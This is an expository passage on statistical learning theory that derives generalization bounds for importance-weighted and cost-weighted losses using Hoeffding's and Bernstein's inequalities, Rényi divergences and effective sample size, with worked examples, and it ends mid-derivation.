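# Generalization bounds for importance-weighted and cost-weighted losses

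## How weighting widens the range of a loss

A generalization bound mathematically guarantees a limit on how far a model's average loss on its training examples can be from its average loss on new ones, where a loss is a number that scores how bad a prediction is. The classical bounds treat all examples alike. People often multiply each example's loss by a weight before averaging, either because the training data came from the wrong population or because some errors do more harm than others. Weighting for the first reason comes from importance sampling, a simulation technique that dates back to the early 1950s. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) covers its use in active learning, model calibration, the handling of wrong labels and fairness between groups.

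An example with weight 100 moves an average as far as a hundred examples with weight 1, so a few unusual draws can decide which model looks best. The standard guarantees reflect this effect only through the largest value that the weighted loss can take. The sample size that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the square of that value.

### What a bound asserts

A learner receives a sample of n examples, each an input x with its correct label, drawn independently from a source distribution Q. It picks a model h from a hypothesis class, which is a set of candidate models such as all straight lines that separate two groups of points or all settings of a neural network's parameters. The loss L(h, x) lies between 0 and 1, and in the simplest version it is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The goal is a low risk R(h), the expected loss under the target distribution P, which describes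 the cases the model will be used on. Because the learner doesn't know P exactly, it can't compute the risk, only the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the sample. In the textbook setting, P and Q are the same, and the problem is to determine how close the empirical risk is to the risk.

Typically, a bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by at most ε. The probability is over the draw of the sample, not the model. With δ = 0.05, the guarantee would fail for at most about one in twenty freshly collected training sets. The value of δ cannot be zero, because a random draw occasionally produces an unrepresentative sample. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that nothing helps in that case, but that its probability shrinks exponentially as n grows. The guarantee also does not depend on the shape of the data distribution,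 since the definition of a generalization bound in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) requires it to hold for every distribution.

A bound for one model fixed in advance does not cover a model that the learner chose because it did well on the same sample, a point central to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Among many models, some will look good by luck, so the empirical error has to be close to the true risk for all of them at once. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) calls a sample ε-representative when every model in the class has an empirical error within ε of its true risk. For a finite class, the union bound shows that the chance of at least one model having a misleading empirical error is no larger than the sum of the chances for each model. With |H| models, it is therefore enough to apply the single-model bound with δ/|H| in place of δ.

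### Weights that correct the data

Now let P and Q differ. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, mention a lender that knows which of its borrowers defaulted but has no such record for the applicants it turned away. The borrowers are draws from Q, while the next people to apply are draws from P. To correct the mismatch, the learner multiplies each loss by the importance weight

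w(x) = P(x) / Q(x),

which is large for the kinds of input that are too scarce in the training data. In a case like the lender's, the weight has a concrete reading. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, show that it equals the overall rate of selection divided by the rate of selection for examples like x. If the lender accepts half of all applicants but only 1% of a certain kind, each accepted applicant of that kind gets a weight of 50 and stands in for the many whom the lender refused.

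The weighted empirical risk is the average over the sample of weight times loss. Its expectation is exactly the target risk, and the proof takes two lines:

E_Q[w(x) L(h, x)] = Σₓ Q(x) · (P(x)/Q(x)) · L(h, x)

= Σₓ P(x) · L(h, x) = R(h).

Q cancels. Each of the n terms in the average has this same expectation, so the average is an unbiased estimate of it. Setting L = 1 in the same two lines shows that importance weights have mean 1 under Q, so a weight of 100 can occur at most once in a hundred draws on average.

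The cancellation works only where Q(x) is positive. If the lender has a fixed rule against accepting anyone from some group, no borrower from that group can appear in the sample, and the sum in the first line omits the group. As n grows, the weighted empirical risk then converges to the target risk minus that group's contribution to it. Owen's lectures on simulation, *Monte Carlo* (2018), give the exact condition, which is that Q must be positive wherever the product of P and the function to be averaged is nonzero. A learner compares many models, whose losses fall on different inputs, so it needs the stronger condition, also given by Owen, that Q is positive wherever P is. Cortes and colleagues (2008) assumed that P and Q cover exactly the same inputs, which is more than the proof requires, because inputs that occur only under Q get weight zero and add nothing to the sum.

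Using weights that depend only on x also assumes that a given input has the same distribution of labels under P as under Q. This situation is usually called covariate shift, as in Kimura and Hino's survey. For the lender, it means that refused applicants would have defaulted at the same rate as accepted applicants with the same recorded details. The assumption would fail if a loan officer turned people down on hunches that were often right.

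### Weights that change the objective

A cost weight c measures how much worse one error is than another. In *Of Dice and Games*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2024) use the standard medical example, in which a missed illness can kill while a false alarm mostly causes stress and expense. They also note that the classical theory of learnability has focused on losses that count all errors equally.

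Importance weights and cost weights both multiply the loss in code, but they serve different purposes. If the lender could draw a fresh sample from P, every importance weight would equal 1 and no correction would be needed. Cost weights would still be needed with perfect data, because a missed tumour would be just as harmful. An importance weight can also be wrong, because it is a factual claim about two populations, whereas a cost weight expresses a judgement about harm that no sample can refute. Importance weights must average 1, while costs can be expressed in any unit.

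Yet one identity joins them. Let D be the distribution of the examples and let c̄ be the mean cost under D. Define a tilted distribution D̃ that gives each example its old probability multiplied by c/c̄, so that expensive examples become more common. Then

E_D[c · L] = c̄ · E_D[(c/c̄) · L] = c̄ · E_D̃[L].

The cost-weighted risk is the mean cost times the ordinary risk under the tilted distribution, a result Zadrozny, Langford and Abe published in 2003. *Machine Learning Reductions*, a web page that collects such results, lists their paper as a way to turn weighted classification into plain classification. Because the mean cost does not depend on the model, the model with the lowest cost-weighted risk under D also makes the fewest errors under D̃. A learner can look for that model either by weighting the losses or by sampling examples in proportion to cost. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer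 to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) weights the losses for a system that decides which cases to pass to human experts.

Suppose a screening test is for an illness that 1% of patients have, and that a missed case costs 50 and a false alarm costs 1. The mean cost c̄ is 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.49. Under the tilted distribution, the ill make up 0.5/1.49 of patients, or about 34%. Minimizing expected cost under the original distribution is the same problem as minimizing the error rate under the tilted one. The normalized costs c/c̄, about 33.6 for the ill and 0.67 for the healthy, are the importance weights that convert the original distribution into the tilted one, so any theorem about importance weights applies to them.

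A weight on an example can represent the cost of an error only if that cost depends on the example and not on which wrong label is predicted. This always holds with two labels, since each example allows only one kind of error. With three or more, it may not. Bressan and colleagues point out that for some viewers, mistaking a romance for a horror film is worse than mistaking it for an action film, and no single weight on the romance captures that difference.

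A loss can use both kinds of weight together. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) multiplies a factor that adjusts for how common a condition is by a factor for the cost of the error. If both factors are 10 for an example, its weight is 100.

### Why the sample grows with the square of the range

The basic tool for bounding an average is an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Let n independent quantities each lie between 0 and M. Then the chance that their average misses its expectation by ε or more satisfies

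Pr(miss ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε² / M²).

An unweighted loss has M = 1. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the largest weight is M, the weighted loss lies between 0 and M, and the inequality applies with that M. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = M² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Nowak (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities*, derives the case M = 1 and proves the general inequality. The proof shows why M is squared. It first bounds the chance of a large overshoot by the expectation of an exponential with a free parameter s. Because the examples are independent, this expectation splits into n factors, one for each example. A lemma bounds each factor by exp(s²M²/8) when the quantity is measured from its mean and lies in an interval of width M. The bound on the chance that the average overshoots by ε therefore has exponent −snε + ns²M²/8. This exponent is smallest at s = 4ε/M²,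 where it equals −2nε²/M². The factor 2 in front of the exponential covers undershoots too.

The table gives the sample sizes for an error of ε = 0.05 with δ = 0.05, first for one model fixed in advance and then for a class of a million models, using the union bound.

| Largest weight M | One fixed model | A million models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 3,501 |
| 10 | 73,778 | 350,088 |
| 100 | about 7.4 million | about 35 million |

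The number of examples required grows with the square of the loss's range but only with the logarithm of the number of models. Making the range a hundred times wider therefore raises the requirement ten-thousandfold, while a million times as many models raises it less than fivefold. For classes too large to count, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) replaces the logarithm of the class size with the logarithm of 1/P(h), where P(h) is the probability that the learner assigns to model h before seeing any data. That makes the bound usable for large neural networks, but the theorem still assumes a loss confined to an interval of fixed width, and widening that interval raises the requirement as much as before.

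Changing the units of the costs leaves the required sample size unchanged. Dividing every cost by 100 brings the range back to 1, but it also reduces the tolerated error from 0.05 to 0.0005. The formula depends on M and ε only through the ratio M/ε, so it still gives 7.4 million. One can reasonably question, though, whether 0.05 is the right tolerance when a single mistake may cost 100.

### Ten examples for a tenth of the target

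For example, if a region A of the input space has probability 0.001 under Q and 0.1 under P, the importance weight is 0.1/0.001 = 100 inside A and about 0.9 (0.9/0.999) outside it.

About ten of 10,000 draws from Q fall in A. Those ten represent a tenth of the target distribution, and the other 9,990 or so represent the rest. With 10,000 draws from P, about 1,000 would fall in A.

Suppose a model is always wrong in A and always right elsewhere, so that its risk is 0.1. In a sample of 10,000, each point in A adds 100/10,000 = 0.01 to the weighted empirical risk. The sample contains ten such points on average, which would give the correct estimate, but the count typically varies by about three either way, so estimates between 0.07 and 0.13 are routine. In a sample of 1,000, each point in A adds 0.1. About 37% of such samples contain no point from A and give an estimate of 0. Another 37% contain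 exactly one and give 0.1, and the rest give 0.2 or more. The estimate is still unbiased, since its average over all samples is 0.1, as the two-line proof shows, but the estimate from a single sample can be far from that average.

Hoeffding's inequality is much more pessimistic than this. For M = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it allows an error of 1.36, which is useless for a risk that cannot exceed 1, while the true standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.03. The formula guarantees that 7.4 million examples are enough, but fewer may also be enough. The bound is loose because the lemma in its proof must hold for any quantity between 0 and M, including one that equals 0 half the time and M the other half. That quantity has the largest possible variance, M²/4, which is 2,500 here. Importance weights cannot be distributed this way because they average 1. In this example, a weight of 100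 occurs once in a thousand draws, and the weighted loss of the model that fails in A has a variance of just under 10. A bound that uses the second moment of the weights, their average square, can account for how rare the large weights are as well as how large they are.

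## Replacing the range by the second moment of the weights

The second moment of the importance weights is the expectation of w² under Q. In the two-region example it equals 0.001 × 100² + 0.999 × 0.9009², or about 10.8, while the squared range M² is 10,000. In general, the second moment is at most M, because no weight exceeds M and the weights average 1. The number of examples required for a guarantee based on the second moment therefore grows at most linearly with M, whereas the number required with Hoeffding's inequality grows with M².

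### The moments of the weights as a divergence

The second moment also measures how far P is from Q. It belongs to a family of such measures that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced, and whose scattered properties van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, collected and proved. For an order α greater than 1, the Rényi divergence is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln Σₓ P(x)^α / Q(x)^(α−1).

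Each term of the sum equals Q(x) · w(x)^α, so the sum is the α-th moment of the weight under Q. In their 2010 paper, Cortes and colleagues work with the exponential of the divergence, which is

d_α = (E_Q[w^α])^(1/(α−1)).

They use base-2 logarithms, while van Erven and Harremoës use natural logarithms, but d_α is the same either way because exponentiating in the same base undoes the logarithm. If P and Q are identical, every d_α equals 1.

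At order 2 the outer exponent is 1, so d_2 is E_Q[w²]. Because the weights have mean 1, their variance is d_2 − 1. Now suppose the largest weight, M, occurs with probability q > 0 under Q. The α-th moment then lies between q · M^α and M^α. Raised to the power 1/(α − 1), both bounds tend to M as α grows, so the limit d_∞ is the range M.

Statisticians call the variance of the weights the chi-squared divergence. It is the sum over x of (P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x), which equals E_Q[(w − 1)²], so it is d_2 − 1, or about 9.8 in the example. A theorem that assumes a small chi-squared divergence therefore makes the same assumption as one that assumes a small d_2.

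The other orders are easier to picture after a change of viewpoint. One factor of w turns an average over Q into an average over P, so E_Q[w^α] equals E_P[w^(α−1)], and

d_α = (E_P[w^(α−1)])^(1/(α−1)).

This is a power mean of the weights that draws from the target would have. At order 2 it is the plain average, the reading that Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, also give. A tenth of the draws from P have weight 100 and the rest have weight 0.9, which again averages 10.8. As α falls to 1, the power mean becomes the geometric mean, and its logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the most widely used measure of the gap between two distributions. Raising the order shifts influence towards the largest weights:

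| Order α | d_α in the two-region example |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 31.6 |
| 4 | 46.4 |
| ∞ | 100 |

The numbers never decrease as the order rises. Van Erven and Harremoës derive this from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. For exponents 0 < a < b, the function t^(b/a) is convex, so E_P[w^b] is at least (E_P[w^a])^(b/a). Taking b-th roots shows that (E_P[w^b])^(1/b) is at least (E_P[w^a])^(1/a). Equality requires w to be constant wherever P is positive, which happens only when P is Q restricted to some event. If the target consisted of region A alone, the weights would be 1,000 inside A and 0 outside, and every order would give 1,000.

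The gap between orders 1 and 2 can be arbitrarily large. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), on simulating rare events, attributes this to the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaging the logarithms of the weights, which reduces the influence of the rare large ones. It treats d_1 as the critical sample size but adds a term for how tightly the logarithms concentrate around their mean. In the example, d_1 alone would be misleading, because it is only 1.44, yet 90% of samples of size 100 contain nothing from region A, which holds a tenth of the target's probability.

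Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025), in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*, write I_α for the α-th moment E_Q[w^α], which is d_α raised to the power α − 1. The two are equal at order 2, but at order 3 in the example, I_3 is about 1,001 and d_3 is 31.6. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, mistakenly equated the α-th moment with d_α at every order. Metelli, Papini and colleagues (2020), in *Importance Sampling Techniques for Policy Optimization*, restored the missing exponent α − 1.

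When an input consists of independent parts, the divergences in this family add across the parts, so the values of d_2 multiply. A feature whose distribution shifts only enough to give d_2 = 1.1 is harmless by itself, but a hundred such independent features give 1.1^100, or about 13,800. Physicists run into this growth when they sample lattice field configurations from a generative model and reweight them towards the true distribution. *Evaluating generative samplers for lattice field theory by scale* (2026) shows that, under mild conditions, the logarithm of d_2 grows in proportion to the volume of the lattice if the model is wrong by the same kind of local term at every site.

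### Effective sample size

Dividing n by d_2 gives the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of direct draws from P that n weighted draws are equivalent to. For 10,000 draws in the two-region example, it is about 925. Rejection sampling keeps each draw with probability w(x)/M and discards the others, so the ones it keeps are draws from P, but as Cortes and colleagues note, it needs M draws on average for each one it keeps. From 10,000 draws it would keep about 100. Since d_2 is never larger than M, weighting always looks at least as good as rejection sampling by this measure.

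The measure is an approximation, though, and Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, show how rough it is. Kong, who proposed the idea in 1992, defined the effective sample size as n times a ratio of variances: the variance of an average over direct draws, divided by the variance of a weighted average with self-normalised weights, which add up to 1. Nobody can compute this ratio without already knowing a good deal about the answer. The route to n/d_2 first ignores the bias that self-normalisation introduces. It then approximates the variance of the weighted average by a Taylor expansion, and in a further expansion drops the term

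E_P[(w − d_2)(L − R)²].

What survives is the direct variance multiplied by d_2, and the loss cancels from the ratio.

The dropped term is zero when a model's errors are unrelated to the weights. For the model that always fails in region A and never elsewhere, it is about 7.1, while the part the formula keeps is 0.97. The true effective sample size for judging that model is about 111, not 925. For a model that is always right in A and wrong on a tenth of everything else, the true figure is about 5,300. A learner may have to compare these two models, but the formula gives one figure for the whole dataset, even though their true effective sample sizes differ nearly fiftyfold. Elvira and colleagues tested the formula on a source and target that were bell curves of equal width with different centres. It overstated the true value at every sample size they tried, and the error grew as the centres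 moved apart.

In practice people estimate the effective sample size from the sample, as (Σw)²/Σw². This is convenient because the weights need only be correct up to a constant factor. As n grows, the estimate divided by n converges to 1/d_2, but in a small sample it can fail when the user most needs a warning. In the 37% of samples of size 1,000 that contain no point from A, all the weights equal 0.9 and the estimate is 1,000, its maximum. One point from A brings it down to 92.5. Martino and Elvira (2026), in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, describe the general problem that near-equal weights may mean either that the source matches the target or that every draw landed in the same unimportant part of the target.

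They also study a family of alternatives, one for each order β, that raise the normalised weights to the power β instead of squaring them. For large samples, the alternative of order β converges to n/d_β, so it is related to the Rényi divergence of order β as the usual formula is to the divergence of order 2. In the two settings that Martino and Elvira simulated, orders above 2 came closest to Kong's definition. But these estimates depend only on the weights in the sample, so they would also give a perfect score to the samples that miss A.

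Even an accurate effective sample size does not show whether the sample is large enough. Elvira and colleagues give the example of estimating the probability of a rare event when P and Q are equal. All the weights are then 1 and the effective sample size is n, but the error relative to the true probability grows without limit as the event becomes rarer.

Metelli and colleagues prove in their 2018 paper, without approximation, that the variance of the weighted empirical risk is at most d_2/n for a loss between 0 and 1. For n = 10,000 in the example, this limits the standard deviation to 0.033, and the standard deviation for the model that fails in A is 0.032. A limit on the variance is weaker than a guarantee with a small δ, and putting 925 in place of n in Hoeffding's inequality for an unweighted loss does not give such a guarantee. With δ = 0.05, the bound on the risk would then be the estimate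 plus 0.040. But the estimate for this model is 0.01 times the number of sample points in A. With probability 6.7%, that number is five or fewer and the estimate is at least 0.05 too low, so the bound would fail more often than the 5% that δ allows.

### From Bernstein's inequality to a bound on the risk

A valid guarantee has to control the range and the variance together. The inequality of the mathematician Sergei Bernstein does this. Let n independent quantities have mean 0 and variance σ², and let none exceed M in absolute value. Then

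Pr(average ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−nε² / (2σ² + 2Mε/3)).

The proof follows Hoeffding's until it bounds the expectation of exp(sZ) for a single quantity Z. Expanding the exponential gives 1, a term that vanishes because the mean is 0, and the terms s^k E[Z^k]/k! for k ≥ 2. The variance enters through the bound E[Z^k] ≤ σ²M^(k−2). Since k! ≥ 2 · 3^(k−2), the sum of the terms with k ≥ 2 is at most that of a geometric series, (s²σ²/2)/(1 − sM/3). Choosing s = ε/(σ² + Mε/3) gives the stated exponent. When ε is small, the exponent is close to −nε²/(2σ²). Hoeffding's exponent has the same form with σ² replaced by M²/4, the largest variance that the range allows.

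To apply this to weighted learning, Cortes and colleagues take Z to be the difference between the weighted loss and the risk of a fixed model h. Its absolute value is at most M. Its variance is E_Q[w²L²] − R(h)², which is at most d_2 because the loss is at most 1. Setting Bernstein's probability equal to δ gives a quadratic equation in the margin ε:

ε² − (2M ln(1/δ)/(3n)) · ε − 2σ² ln(1/δ)/n = 0.

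Solving it, and using the fact that the square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, gives their theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + 2M ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 d_2 ln(1/δ)/n),

where R̂_w(h) is the weighted empirical risk. The range now appears divided by n, and only d_2 appears with the slower square root of n. Cortes and colleagues pair the theorem with a lower bound that also depends on d_2, so the dependence is no accident of the proof.

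The table gives the two parts of the margin for the two-region example with δ = 0.05, along with the margin from the one-sided Hoeffding inequality.

| n | Term in d_2 | Term in M | Bernstein margin | Hoeffding margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 12.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 3.87 |
| 10,000 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.10 | 1.22 |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.39 |

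At n = 10,000, Bernstein's inequality gives an informative margin of 0.10, while Hoeffding's margin is still uninformative and reaches 0.10 only at about 1.5 million examples. Guaranteeing a margin of 0.05 takes about 30,000 examples with Bernstein's inequality, solved directly for n, and 6 million with Hoeffding's. Bernstein's margin at n = 10,000 is still about three times the standard deviation of the estimate for the model that fails in A, partly because the theorem covers every model and every pair of distributions with the same M and d_2.

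The union bound extends the theorem to a finite hypothesis class, with ln|H| + ln(1/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). With 10,000 examples, going from one model to a million raises the margin from 0.10 to 0.30. A margin of 0.05 for a million models takes about 168,000 examples, compared with 34 million under Hoeffding's inequality. For infinite classes, Cortes and colleagues point to covering numbers, which count how many models it takes to approximate all the others.

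### When the largest weight still matters

The term in M shrinks faster than the term in d_2, so it dominates only in small samples. The two are equal at

n = 2M² ln(1/δ) / (9 d_2),

which is about 616 in the two-region example. With a million models the crossover moves up to about 3,500, because the term in M grows in proportion to the logarithm and the term in d_2 only with its square root.

If the region is much rarer, with probability one in ten million under Q and one in a thousand under P, the weight there is 10,000, yet d_2 is about 11, almost what it was before. The crossover is now around 6 million examples. At n = 10,000 the term in d_2 is still about 0.08, but the term in M is 2.0, so the theorem guarantees nothing, even though the region can add at most 0.001 to any hypothesis's risk.

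An upper bound on the risk does not need the term in M. The loss and the weights are never negative, and e^(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2 when x is not negative, so the expectation of exp(−s · w · L) is at most exp(−sR + s²d_2/2). The same argument with s = ε/d_2 limits the chance that the weighted empirical risk falls short of the risk by ε to exp(−nε²/(2d_2)), and the margin is the term in d_2 alone. The weights can be unbounded as long as d_2 is finite. The asymmetry arises because an estimate can fall short only by missing some of the large weights, and each miss lowers the estimate only slightly, while a single large weight in the sample can push it far too high.

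The term in M is necessary for guarantees in that other direction. If one draw in a sample of 10,000 falls in the rare region, it adds 10,000/10,000 = 1 to the weighted empirical risk of any model that errs there, even if the model's true risk is 0.001. This happens in about one sample in a thousand, so a guarantee with δ well below 0.001 has to allow for it. Choosing the model with the lowest weighted empirical risk depends on both directions. The upper bound on the risk protects against choosing a bad model whose empirical risk happens to be low. To be confident that the chosen model is close to the best in the class, we also need a bound on how far the best model's empirical risk can exceed its true risk.

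### A smaller second moment when the risk is low

Using d_2 as the limit on the variance assumes that the model could be wrong everywhere. A model with low risk has a weighted loss of 0 on most inputs, and its variance should be smaller. Cortes and colleagues quantify this in a lemma. For a loss between 0 and 1 and any order α of at least 1,

E_Q[w²L²] ≤ d_(α+1) · R(h)^(1 − 1/α).

The proof begins by moving one factor of w into the distribution, which turns the left side into E_P[w · L²], or Σₓ P(x) w(x) L². Next it splits P(x) into P(x)^(1/α) and P(x)^(1 − 1/α), and groups the former with the weight and the latter with the loss. Hölder's inequality, a generalization of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, bounds the sum of the products by

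(E_P[w^α])^(1/α) · (E_P[L^(2α/(α−1))])^(1 − 1/α).

The factor with the weight is exactly d_(α+1). In the other factor, the loss is raised to an exponent greater than 1, which does not increase a number between 0 and 1, so that factor is at most R(h)^(1 − 1/α). Cortes and colleagues state the lemma for every positive α, but this form of Hölder's inequality is valid only for α ≥ 1, the range that their theorem uses. At α = 1, the bound is d_2 and does not depend on the risk. As α tends to infinity, the bound tends to M · R(h).

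A higher α gives a larger divergence but also a higher power of the risk, so the best choice depends on the risk. In the two-region example, the lemma's bound for a model with risk 0.01 is 10.8 at α = 1, 3.2 at α = 2 and 1.0 in the limit. At risk 0.2 the order reverses, and the bound is 10.8 at α = 1 and 20 in the limit. The switch happens near a risk of 0.1, which is region A's share of the target, because a model with lower risk cannot be wrong on all of A.

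Putting the limit of 1.0 into the theorem in place of d_2 cuts the margin at n = 10,000 from 0.10 to 0.044. The term in M supplies nearly half of what remains, so a low risk makes the largest weight matter again. The risk also now appears on both sides of the inequality, and nobody knows it in advance, so one has to solve for it. If a model has a weighted empirical risk of 0, the solution in the limit is

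R(h) ≤ 3.2 · M ln(1/δ) / n.

At 10,000 examples this gives 0.096, barely better than before. At a million it gives 0.001, compared with 0.008 for the version with d_2. The bound shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n, and intermediate orders α give a rate of n to the power −α/(α + 1).

A year earlier, Mansour and colleagues had used Hölder's inequality to bound a model's expected loss under the target in terms of its expected loss under the source, without reweighting. For a loss of at most 1 and α greater than 1, the target risk is at most (d_α · source risk)^(1 − 1/α). The model that fails throughout A has a source risk of 0.001. With α = 2, the bound on its target risk is √(10.8 × 0.001), about 0.104, and its actual target risk is 0.1. They also construct distributions that nearly attain the bound, so it can't be improved much without further assumptions.

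Another way to benefit from a low variance is to estimate it. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove versions of Bernstein's inequality that use the sample variance of the losses, so the user needs neither d_2 nor the true risk. They also propose a learning method that favours models whose losses vary little across the sample. Its excess risk, the gap between the chosen model and the best one in the class, can shrink like 1/n in some situations where choosing by average loss alone gives 1/√n. With importance weights, the sample variance, like the estimated effective sample size, cannot reflect a region that the sample misses. If the sample misses region A, the model that always fails there has a sample variance and an empirical risk of 0. The guarantee holds for such samples only because it includes a term in M/n, so a user of the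 empirical bound still has to know how large the weights can get.

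## Guarantees when the weights have no upper limit

Many ordinary pairs of distributions have no largest weight, and a bound with a term in M then guarantees nothing at any sample size. Suppose that P and Q are Gaussian distributions (bell curves) with the same standard deviation, and that the mean of P lies Δ standard deviations above the mean of Q. At a point z standard deviations above the mean of Q, the weight is

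w = exp(Δz − Δ²/2),

which grows without limit as z increases. Shalizi (2012), in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, takes Δ = 0.05, a shift so small that the two curves almost coincide on a plot. The weight reaches 2 only at about 14 standard deviations, farther out than any real sample will extend, but M is still infinite.

The second moment hardly notices such remote points. The average of exp(2Δz) over a standard Gaussian is exp(2Δ²), so

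d_2 = exp(−Δ²) · exp(2Δ²) = exp(Δ²).

A shift of 0.05 gives a d_2 of 1.0025, a shift of 1 gives 2.7, a shift of 2 gives 55, and a shift of 3 gives about 8,100. Because the values of d_2 multiply across independent dimensions, a shift of one standard deviation in each of ten dimensions gives e^10, or about 22,000. The effective sample size of 10,000 such draws is less than one half.

A finite d_2 can therefore be too large to be useful. In their 2010 paper, Cortes and colleagues discuss a case in which the target lies far from the source relative to the sample size. With a shift of ten standard deviations, d_2 is e^100, or about 3 × 10^43. The largest of 10,000 draws typically lies about four standard deviations above the source mean, and its weight is only exp(40 − 50), or 0.00005. The weighted average then gives a probability close to 0 for every event and for its complement.

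### A source narrower than the target

If the two Gaussians have different widths, even d_2 can be infinite. The second moment is the integral of P²/Q. Far from the centre, P² falls like exp(−x²/σ_P²), while 1/Q grows like exp(x²/(2σ_Q²)). The integral is finite only if the fall outpaces the growth, which requires

σ_Q > σ_P/√2 ≈ 0.71 σ_P.

The main text of the 2018 paper by Metelli and colleagues gives the condition as σ_P < 2σ_Q, a slip for σ_P < √2 · σ_Q, which follows from the formula in their appendix. The same appendix works out how the weights behave for each ratio of widths:

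| Width of the source | Largest weight | Moments of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| σ_Q above σ_P | finite | all finite |
| σ_Q equal to σ_P, different means | infinite | all finite |
| σ_Q between 0.71 σ_P and σ_P | infinite | d_2 finite, some higher moments infinite |
| σ_Q at or below 0.71 σ_P | infinite | d_2 infinite |

In the last two rows, the weights have a power-law tail, and their moment of order α is finite only when α < σ_P²/(σ_P² − σ_Q²).

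A narrow source inside a wide target is a difficult case, even though every draw from Q is also a plausible draw from P. Cortes and colleagues use the example of equal means, σ_Q = 1 and σ_P = 10. On average, fewer than one of 10,000 draws from Q lies more than 4 from the centre, but 69% of the target does. The most extreme draw in a sample of size n has a weight of order n^0.99. A few such points can outweigh the rest of the sample and determine which model the learner picks.

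Cortes and colleagues also ran a simulation, which they say was prompted by seeing importance weighting fail in practice. The target was an even mixture of two Gaussians in the plane, centred at (0, 0) and (0, 2). The source was a similar mixture with a different width, centred at (0, 0) and (2, 0). Points inside the unit circle around the origin had positive labels and all others had negative ones. The learner chose whichever line tangent to that circle had the lowest weighted empirical risk. Each setting had 40 runs, with samples of up to 5,000 points.

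When σ_Q/σ_P was 0.75, the error settled fairly quickly as the sample grew. When the ratio was 0.3, the error was still close to 50% at 5,000 points and varied widely between runs. The paper's introduction gives the ratio as σ_P/σ_Q, but the figure caption and a later section give it as σ_Q/σ_P. The condition on d_2 shows that σ_Q/σ_P is correct, because 0.75 is just above the limit of 0.71 and 0.3 is far below it. If the ratio were σ_P/σ_Q, the source would be wider than the target and the weights would be bounded in both settings, so the failure at 0.3 would have no explanation.

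Neither Hoeffding's nor Bernstein's inequality can explain the success at 0.75, because the weights there are unbounded and their moments above order 2.3 are infinite.

### Splitting an unbounded average into bounded ones

To cover such cases, the 2010 paper proves a theorem that assumes only a finite d_2. The proof replaces the average of an unbounded quantity by many averages of quantities that are 0 or 1. Let T(t) be the probability under Q that the weighted loss w · L of a model exceeds a threshold t, and let T̂(t) be the fraction of the sample in which it does. For any non-negative quantity, the mean is the area under the curve of tail probabilities:

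R(h) = ∫₀^∞ T(t) dt and R̂_w(h) = ∫₀^∞ T̂(t) dt.

In the two-region example, the weighted loss of the model that always fails in A exceeds t with probability 0.001 for every t below 100 and never exceeds 100. The area is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, which is the model's risk.

Each T̂(t) is a proportion, so ordinary theorems can bound its distance from T(t). A bound that allows the same error at every threshold is useless, however, because a constant error adds up to infinity over an infinite range of thresholds. The proof therefore needs a relative deviation bound, which tolerates less error for rarer events. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model and every threshold satisfy

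T(t) − T̂(t) ≤ ε · √T(t), where ε = 2√(C/n) and C = k ln(2en/k) + ln(4/δ).

The square root is the natural scale because the standard deviation of a rare event's observed proportion is about √(T/n). With k = 10, δ = 0.05 and a million examples, ε is 0.023. The observed proportion may then fall below the true probability by up to 0.012 for an event with probability 1/4, but by only up to 0.00023 for an event with probability 1/10,000.

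The number k is the pseudo-dimension of the class, which replaces the logarithm of the number of models when the class is infinite. It is the largest number of inputs that can each be given a threshold so that the models' losses fall above and below the thresholds in every possible combination. For a loss of 0 or 1, k is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the standard measure of how rich a set of classifiers is. Weighting doesn't change k if all the weights are positive, because multiplying each threshold by the weight at its input preserves every combination.

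The proof of the relative deviation bound uses a second sample of the same size. If some proportion in the first sample is far below its true value, the same proportion in the second sample has a reasonable chance of being at least the true value, so a large gap between the two samples is likely too. Randomly swapping the members of each pair of points between the samples turns this gap into a sum of independent terms with mean 0, which Hoeffding's inequality controls. The events "weighted loss above t" pick out at most (2en/k)^k different subsets of the 2n points, and the union bound extends the result to all of them.

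It remains to add up the errors over the thresholds. Let V² be the second moment of the weighted loss, which is at most d_2 and equals the integral of 2t · T(t). Below t = V, no tail probability exceeds 1, so the errors add up to at most εV. Between V and V/ε, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

ε ∫ √(2t · T(t)) · (1/√(2t)) dt ≤ εV · √(½ ln(1/ε)).

Above V/ε, the proof gives up on the sample and uses the whole remaining tail as the error. Since t is at least V/ε there, the tail adds up to at most ε/(2V) times V², or εV/2. In total,

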